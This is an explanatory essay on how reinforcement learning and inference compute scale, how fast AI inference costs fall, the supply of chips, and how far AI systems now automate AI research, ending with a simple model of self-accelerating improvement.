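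He checked the rule against OpenAI's later models. In a chart from the launch of o3, RL compute grows by four orders of magnitude over the training of o1 and then o3, and accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 per cent, which is nearly the same slope. OpenAI's charts of scores against tokens also show that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to reach the same score as o3, which had about ten times as much RL. On tests of software engineering and graduate-level science, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

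Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, that Ord read slopes from a handful of points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. Ord had already answered part of the first objection, but the other two stand. The paper version from November 2025, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a copy of the charts on which OpenAI did print the relative amounts of compute, and both charts do cover a factor of 100.

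Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence than the training curves, because a new model may differ from the last in both pre-training and RL. If GPT-5 started from a better base model than o3, RL explains less of the threefold reduction in tokens. Even the training curves may overstate what RL stores in the weights, because they don't show answer length at each point. If o1's answers grew longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did, longer reasoning also caused some of the rise on the RL chart.

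Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, questioned the rule from the opposite direction. He guessed that Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, had at least 10,000 times as much RL as some early version of it. If the rule held, that early version should match the finished Grok 4 when given 100 times as much inference. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a model with little RL stops benefiting from extra inference much sooner. In his view, the reason to do RL is to get results that the earlier model couldn't reach with any amount of inference.

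Epoch AI agrees that RL has made new tasks possible in this sense, including many of METR's, though mostly through longer outputs. Ord himself says RL taught Claude to make use of answers 30 times as long, so he can accept that the early Grok would fall short. But then his rule can apply only where both models are still improving with more inference. It measures RL by how much inference it replaces, which leaves out any gain from raising the point at which more inference stops helping.

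### Why RL was cheap at first

RL needs large increases in compute to improve a model, but this hardly mattered while RL used so little compute. Suppose RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Ten times as much RL would then raise total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, an increase of about 9 per cent. By Ord's rule, this improves the model as much as tripling the length of every answer. For a company with many customers, the extra training would take less compute than the longer answers.

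Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute from 2 units to 11, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had reached this point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In the November paper, he expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times as much RL, after which further gains would require large increases in total training compute.

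At his most pessimistic, Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one of the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times as much pre-training. He assumes that 100 times as much pre-training is worth 1,000 times as much inference, then squares the 1,000 to convert it into RL, which magnifies any error in the first step. At the rate Jones found in the board game Hex, 100 times as much training replaces only about 225 times as much search, and the same calculation gives about 50,000 times as much RL. That is a twentieth of Ord's figure, though still more than any company could easily afford, and the choice between the two figures depends largely on experiments with a board game.

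### How little a model learns from each attempt

Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL may scale badly because each attempt gives the model little information. He measures that information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Pre-training gives the model feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in pre-training, the model can already predict most text fairly well, so Ord estimates that each token adds only about 3 bits. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4 trained on about ten trillion tokens and that its trillion or so weights take up about 30 trillion bits, which is 3 bits of storage per token.

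In RL with a simple right-or-wrong reward, the model gets its feedback only at the end of an attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the result gives it on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half and only 0.08 bits when p is 1 per cent. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so it could learn less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, or less than a thirty-thousandth of what pre-training offers. For agents working on long tasks, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens, which would make the ratio about three million to one.

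These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that they may matter less than they seem. A developer can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Information also varies in value, and knowing whether a program works is probably more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty web comment.

A low rate of information can explain RL's shallow slope only if RL's disadvantage grows during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but stay just as steep. The disadvantage does grow when attempts get longer. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. The total number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts. If the model gains equally from each tenfold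 increase in attempts, this alone would halve the slope.

Ord's best guess is that RL succeeds anyway because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pre-training taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. He therefore expects reasoning models to improve at the tasks companies train them for, but to gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. SPIRAL may be a counterexample, since training on simple games improved its models' performance in mathematics.

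### What a better training recipe can change

Ord's estimate comes from the methods OpenAI used for its first reasoning models. To show that better ones exist, Epoch AI points to a study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of doing RL and combined the best into a recipe named ScaleRL. One run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, on a much smaller model with 8 billion weights. (They put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute, so it still belonged to the cheap period.)

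They described the share of problems a model solves after RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. For the longest run, a curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest stage, predicted the second half well. That curve had a ceiling of 64.5 per cent and a B of 1.70.

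With that value of B, the tenfold increase in compute around the midpoint takes the model from 12 to 88 per cent of its total gain. The next tenfold increase adds only another 12 per cent. A model with a steep curve therefore gets most of its improvement quickly and then gains little from more of the same training.

Many of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested mainly affected how fast the model learned, but a few raised the ceiling on its performance. In one early experiment, calculating the model's last layer at higher precision raised that ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. The change removed small mismatches between the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the weights. It made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once combined with their other improvements, but it still helped a larger one.

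Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Ord's figure is very sensitive to this slope. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its RL line since o1, the line would be about as steep as the one for inference, and 100 times as much RL compute would give about the same gain as 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI thinks some improvement is likely, because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total. But it accepts that ScaleRL used far less compute than o1 or o3, and the o3 curve showed no sign of a steeper slope by April 2025.

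Khatri and colleagues also found two ways to raise the ceiling, each supporting a different part of Ord's account. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute, so RL works better on top of more pre-training. Raising the output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score, so part of the benefit depended on longer answers.

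The curves show performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, which is an easier test than problems from a different subject. They also can't be extended very far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most developers have, and that a straight line on a logarithmic chart fits the earlier results about as well. Predictions in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and those for programming and planning were less steady, so a prediction about a millionfold increase deserves little trust.

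### Newer models at the same length and cost

Models have continued to improve at a fixed number of tokens since Ord's decomposition. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a smaller proportion than the number of tokens.

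Part of the reason may be that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Epoch AI cites evidence that the difficulty of the problems they can solve this way, in a single pass, is growing exponentially. Some tasks that used to take a long chain of thought may therefore need only a short one. But RL doesn't seem to drive this trend, and the trend may depend on larger models. If so, the improvement comes from pre-training, and customers pay for it through a higher price per token.

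The most careful comparison at equal budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with the same software and token limits (5 to 30 million per attempt). The newer versions usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. This supports Kokotajlo's view that later models don't level off at the same point as earlier ones. It doesn't show that RL was responsible, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have made other changes between versions.

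Such an improvement counts as a change in the weights under the equal-budget test, but it may barely show in short answers. McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with small budgets increasingly understate what new models can do.

Scores have also risen without longer answers at everyday lengths. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting used about 15,000 output tokens per task, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 while using fewer tokens. OpenAI says in a guide for developers that GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort beat GPT-5.5 with high effort on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, using the same surrounding software.

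Results at several effort settings allow a crude version of Ord's decomposition. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on Agents' Last Exam was 13.1 points above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort it was 11.4 points ahead, at about a quarter of Fable 5's estimated cost. So going from medium effort to the best score added only 1.7 points, much less than the difference between the two models. OpenAI chose the test and the rival, and the models come from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. But the result differs sharply from the 2025 pattern, in which longer answers brought most of the gain.

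Raw scores can hide a difference in spending. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that in 2025 Grok 4 scored about 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, and GPT-5 scored 9.9 per cent. But Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 per puzzle and GPT-5 cost $0.73, so the scores don't show which would have done better for the same money.

A higher effort setting doesn't always mean higher spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September 2026 results for a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a task. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and summarising long sessions.

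| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Total cost | With OpenAI's features | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, Astra did best and cost the least at maximum effort, presumably because thinking harder about each move let it avoid many useless ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the more usual pattern, in which a model's score flattens as it reasons for longer.

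Changing the harness affected scores more than any change in reasoning effort. With OpenAI's two features and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent, far above its best result with the standard harness, and at a lower cost. OpenAI had earlier found that the same features roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games while cutting its output tokens to a sixth. Neither more training nor longer reasoning produced that gain, but someone comparing an old model without the features to a new one with them could easily attribute it to the new model's training.

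## Whether the cost of inference falls fast enough

If each advance in AI needs several times as much inference per use as the last, AI systems could keep setting records at prices that hardly anyone would pay. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found some evidence of this trend in agents. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given ability falls so fast that each high price is temporary.

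### What an agent costs by the hour

METR rates agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours by late 2025. Ord notes that over the same seven years, the number of weights in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Researchers also found ways to cut costs substantially, so the growth in cost was much harder to estimate.

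He proposes comparing agents by an hourly rate:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's time horizon / hours a person would need for it

Suppose an agent's time horizon triples in a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same and the agent competes with people on cost as well as before. If the cost grows ninefold, the hourly cost triples, so the agent can do longer tasks but competes less well on cost.

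Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model to answer the question, because METR keeps adding compute until performance has clearly stopped rising, and sometimes goes far past that point. He instead used a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending. The line for humans rises steadily, at about $120 an hour, while each agent's curve rises quickly and then flattens. The lowest hourly cost on each agent's curve, at a point Ord calls the sweet spot, ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

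Those rates are all far below a person's, but they rose steeply as the agents approached their limits. The last column of the table multiplies Ord's hourly costs by the length of the task.

| Worker | Length of task | Hourly cost | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Software engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

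GPT-5 cost about 25 times as much to run on a task less than three times as long. An agent also fails half the time on tasks at its full time horizon, so the customer may pay $525 for a failed attempt.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and near their limits. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

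The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The chart covers only a few models, and METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1. Ord suspected that these estimates were several times too high. He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which is necessary to show that costs are rising. Grok 4 came out after o3, yet its lowest hourly cost was a hundredth of o3's.

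Dividing spending by the time horizon can also overstate the hourly cost. Suppose the chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task. Raising that limit to $240 might let the agent finish some eight-hour tasks, which would help lift its measured time horizon to two hours. Dividing $240 by two gives $120 an hour, but the agent would have needed the full $240 only for the eight-hour tasks, which works out to $30 an hour.

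### Longer tasks or a larger share of the wage

An agent may cost more to run only because its tasks are longer, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compares its cost with what a person would charge for the same work. He expects an agent's cost to rise roughly in proportion to the length of the task at first, as a person's does. Beyond some length, he expects the agent to need more and more compute for each further gain.

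A better model can do the same tasks for less money and stay in the proportional range for longer. Developers could repeat that kind of progress indefinitely without the cost of AI approaching the cost of people.

If a new model can do longer tasks only by using more inference, and its cost rises from 3 to 50 per cent of a human's, most of the possible gain from spending more on inference has been used up. Another such increase would make the model more expensive than a person.

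Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly came from models doing longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. He allows for exceptions, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the advances probably relied on much more inference relative to human cost. His charts use invented data to illustrate the two kinds of progress, so they are not evidence for his suspicion about 2025.

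In Ord's figures, GPT-5 cost about 11 per cent as much as an engineer on 45-minute tasks and the same as an engineer on two-hour tasks, so the model's cost relative to an engineer's rose with task length. The chart has too few reliable costs to show whether this relative cost also rises from one model to the next.

More inference can be worth paying for even while it raises an agent's cost relative to a person's. In fields where answers are easy to check, Greenblatt thinks eight times as much inference might double the length of task an agent can do. The human cost would only double, so the agent's cost as a share of it would rise fourfold with each doubling. An agent that started at 1 per cent of the human cost could take on tasks about ten times as long before it cost as much as a person. It would then be using 1,000 times as much inference per task.

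### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI mainly objects that Ord's analysis includes only models that were among the best available when they were released. The analysis therefore can't show how much less it would cost to use a later model for work that once required one of the best.

Several changes lower the cost of inference. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one. Distillation is especially effective once a leading model can write good chains of thought for small models to imitate. Developers can also train a model to reason more concisely and use fewer tokens per answer, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

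Faster software lowers the cost of each token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it would have produced itself. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple the speed at which a system generates text. Speculative decoding doesn't help the system process its input, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. New generations of chips also reduce the price of each calculation.

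GPT-5.2 needed roughly one-ninth as many tokens as o4-mini to reach the same FrontierMath score, a drop that combines several of these changes. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold over eight months. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold in a year.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the general trend is for the cost of inference to fall by a factor of five to ten each year. If a complicated piece of software cost $50,000 to build with the first system able to do it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

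Distillation may not be able to sustain this fall in cost. Below some size, a model probably can't hold enough general skill to work as an agent, however good its teacher. Epoch AI also notes that heavily distilled models do particularly well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle. Part of the measured fall in cost may therefore come from small models that match a large model's benchmark score but are less useful.

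### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of the annual fall in inference prices differ by more than a factor of seven, largely because the studies measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching each score at each date on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how list prices changed across the market, after adjusting for how capable the models were.

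| Study | Price measured | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | a fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | cheapest way to a fixed benchmark score | 13 times |
| Zhu | a token from a model of fixed capability | 1.7 times (about 40%) |
| Zhu | a completed task at fixed capability | none established |

In the most striking example from Roodman's work, the price of reaching a given test score fell at a rate equivalent to about 80-fold a year, compared with his average of 13-fold. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that a version of o3 released in January 2025 cost 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004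 a question in mid-2026, and puts the fall at roughly 725-fold in under 18 months.

The average also hides a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that costs on the five benchmarks fell by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later, which is still nearly a fivefold fall in a year. If the two years are counted from when a model first reached a score, new abilities may still get cheap as quickly as old ones did, but if they are calendar years, the whole trend is weakening. Claims about a longer period deserve more caution because, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the data begin in 2023 and the figures for earlier years are extrapolations.

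Zhu's index falls more slowly partly because it covers the whole market, while Roodman's study assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. But even the lowest prices for highly capable models in Zhu's data fell by only about 57 per cent a year, compared with 92 per cent in Roodman's study. Measuring the price per token instead of the cost of completing a task explains some of the remaining gap. In the FrontierMath case, the price per token nearly tripled while the cost of the work fell to a third.

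Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price of the models in Zhu's index rose slightly. Capability-adjusted prices fell only because the newer models were better. The improvement came in jumps when companies released new models, and two months accounted for half of it. From January to July 2026, the index showed no fall, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate one.

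Zhu's per-task result leaves open whether completed tasks kept getting cheaper, because all twelve of his intervals include zero. The intervals also rest on token counts that Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026, and that Zhu had to apply to earlier months too. His series covers only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their performance in Epoch AI's data, so he says it can't test Roodman's finding.

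Zhu's audit of the capability scale gives a better reason to doubt precise rates. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that models may have been trained on their questions. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one standard way of handling measurement error it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 53 to 30 per cent. A price index depends on the size of the gaps between models, which benchmarks can badly mismeasure even when they agree on the ranking.

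Training accounts for part of the fall in inference prices. Gundlach and colleagues used open models to limit the effect of competition, adjusted for falling hardware prices, and found a threefold annual gain from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a range of 1.54 to 6.75. It attributes the faster fall in raw prices to cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers' use of extra training compute to reduce inference compute through distillation and overtraining. Distilling a large model into a small one, for example, lowers the customer's inference bill but requires the developer to do more training.

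### The newest ability and last year's

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. A customer who always wants the best model therefore pays more each year, even though they found that the price of reaching a fixed score falls.

Suppose the cost of the newest ability triples every year, and the cost of each ability falls to a fifth every year after it first appears. These are the lowest rates in the two ranges from Gundlach and colleagues.

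| Year an ability first appears | Cost at first | One year later | Two years later | Wait until it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $20 | $4 | none |
| 1 | $300 | $60 | $12 | 0.7 years |
| 2 | $900 | $180 | $36 | 1.4 years |
| 3 | $2,700 | $540 | $108 | 2.0 years |

Everything in the table becomes cheap, as Epoch AI expects, but a customer who never pays more than $100 for a task waits longer for each new ability, as Ord expects. If the initial cost of new abilities grows g-fold a year, and the cost of each one then falls d-fold a year, the wait grows by log g / log d years for every year of progress. Here that is 0.68 years, so abilities that the newest models gain one year apart reach this customer about 1.7 years apart. If the initial cost grew 18-fold a year instead, they would arrive 2.8 years apart.

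Greenblatt's distinction determines how much this delay matters. If the year-3 system does tasks that would take a person 27 times as long as the year-0 tasks, $2,700 buys as much work per dollar as $100 did, and nobody has a reason to wait. But a benchmark's questions stay the same length, so longer tasks can't explain why running it would cost more. The extra money buys a better chance of answering the questions correctly, and its value depends on what a right answer is worth. A company might pay $2,700 to find a flaw in software that handles its payments, but not to sort its expenses slightly more accurately.

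### Whether there are enough chips

Whether prices fall also depends on the supply of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. It counted the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that every user received at least 35 tokens a second and that each request produced 1,000 tokens of output.

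| Input per request | Possible output worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second |

Making the input 16 times as long reduces the chips' output by a factor of 40. At 35 tokens a second each, the same chips could serve about 570 million users with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 14 million agents with 128,000. To produce each token, the chips fetch roughly 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, but hundreds of users can share that fetch. For every token, the chips also have to fetch the stored calculations about each user's own text, which can't be shared. These come to about 0.3 gigabytes for the shorter input and about 4 gigabytes for the longer one. The chips also have to process the longer input before they can respond to it.

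Agents that work on large software projects need those long inputs, so a shortage would affect them first. Epoch AI estimated that demand could already be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Global token use was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year.

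The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Better efficiency can also either reduce or increase demand for chips. A customer who switches to a small model uses less chip time per token, but cheaper and better models attract new uses. Still, Epoch AI expected demand at current prices to outgrow supply, which would push up the price of tokens from the largest models.

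Supply has since grown faster than Epoch AI projected, though not tenfold. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Raw power is a poor guide because inference also depends on how quickly chips fetch data from memory and communicate with each other.

Memory also limits how many chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated chip production from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory. They concluded that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Slow data centre construction could delay this.

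Compute showed signs of scarcity in the autumn of 2026. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon raised one of its rental prices for Nvidia's H100 from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. The chip first shipped in 2022, and old chips normally get cheaper. One seller's price doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that hardware costs don't always fall. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

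Epoch AI doesn't expect a shortage to price ordinary users out of AI. They could move to smaller models, which keep improving, while companies reserve the largest for work such as programming, where the best results justify a high price. A developer that wants its newest model to generate training data can't switch to a smaller one as easily, since it would solve fewer of the hard problems. Generating the data also uses chips that could serve paying customers. When capacity is short, the cost of a round of self-training therefore includes the lost revenue from those customers, even if the developer owns every chip.

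## AI systems doing AI research, and how fast the loop can turn

An AI agent can help build a better model without writing any of that model's training data. It can speed up the training software, test a new training method, or find a bug in an experiment. The agent uses inference compute while it works, but it produces code, methods, datasets or new weights that the developer can use for every later model.

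Using AI systems to do AI research is a third path to self-improvement, alongside self-training and longer reasoning. As with self-training, the developer spends compute once for a lasting gain, but the next model doesn't have to train on the agent's outputs to benefit. If an agent writes a faster program for multiplying matrices, the developer can finish training the next model sooner, even if that program isn't in the training data.

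### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's agent for improving algorithms. It keeps a population of programs that are candidate solutions to the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, typically provided by the user, scores the new versions. The best of these become the starting point for further changes. The language model's weights stay fixed, so AlphaEvolve is a form of amplification, and Google keeps the results as code.

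Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives the company's own figures for the savings. AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small program for a heavily used calculation, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to improve a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

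A program that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that saved 1 per cent of the whole training run, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, most of them from other parts of the software. One per cent of a very expensive training run is still a lot of money, but a loop that gained only this much per round would barely speed itself up.

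In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to produce "growth spurts" because agents may improve one part of the training process very quickly until the other parts account for nearly all the remaining compute. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast, whereas better training methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result by orders of magnitude.

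AlphaEvolve also needs an evaluator that rewards the right thing. This evaluator is fairly easy to write for a kernel, which has to give the correct output as quickly as possible. Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions.

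A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The agent had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether later rounds saved as much as the first.

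### How much of the research AI systems now do

Most of the evidence on how far AI systems have automated AI research comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude either collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

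Anthropic used Claude to produce these ratings. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The rapid rise since February is hard to dismiss, but the exact percentage depends on Claude's rating of its own role.

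A share of the work also doesn't measure speed. If the index measured working time, the 26 per cent took no time, and people did everything else at the same speed as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, but new delays appear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the constraint because people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

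OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has met this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI's agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But in the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also do very little of the high-level planning.

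OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would choose its own research questions and need less supervision. That would be a much larger change than a better intern, because it would automate the decisions that people now make between tasks.

Estimates of how much agents help also depend heavily on what researchers measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic has reported a gain of about four times for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. The extra code may reflect more progress, but it may also come from longer programs or from experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

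Formal tests also don't settle how close a model is to replacing researchers. Anthropic concluded in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track other measures, such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to equipment instead of people.

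### When improvement speeds itself up

Suppose A measures an AI system's ability or efficiency. A simple equation for its growth when AI systems do the research is

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much an improvement in A speeds up further improvement. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

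| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | no limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | no limit |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 41 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 24 months |

When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at a definite date. The equation could describe the growth well for a while before some physical limit kept A from becoming infinite.

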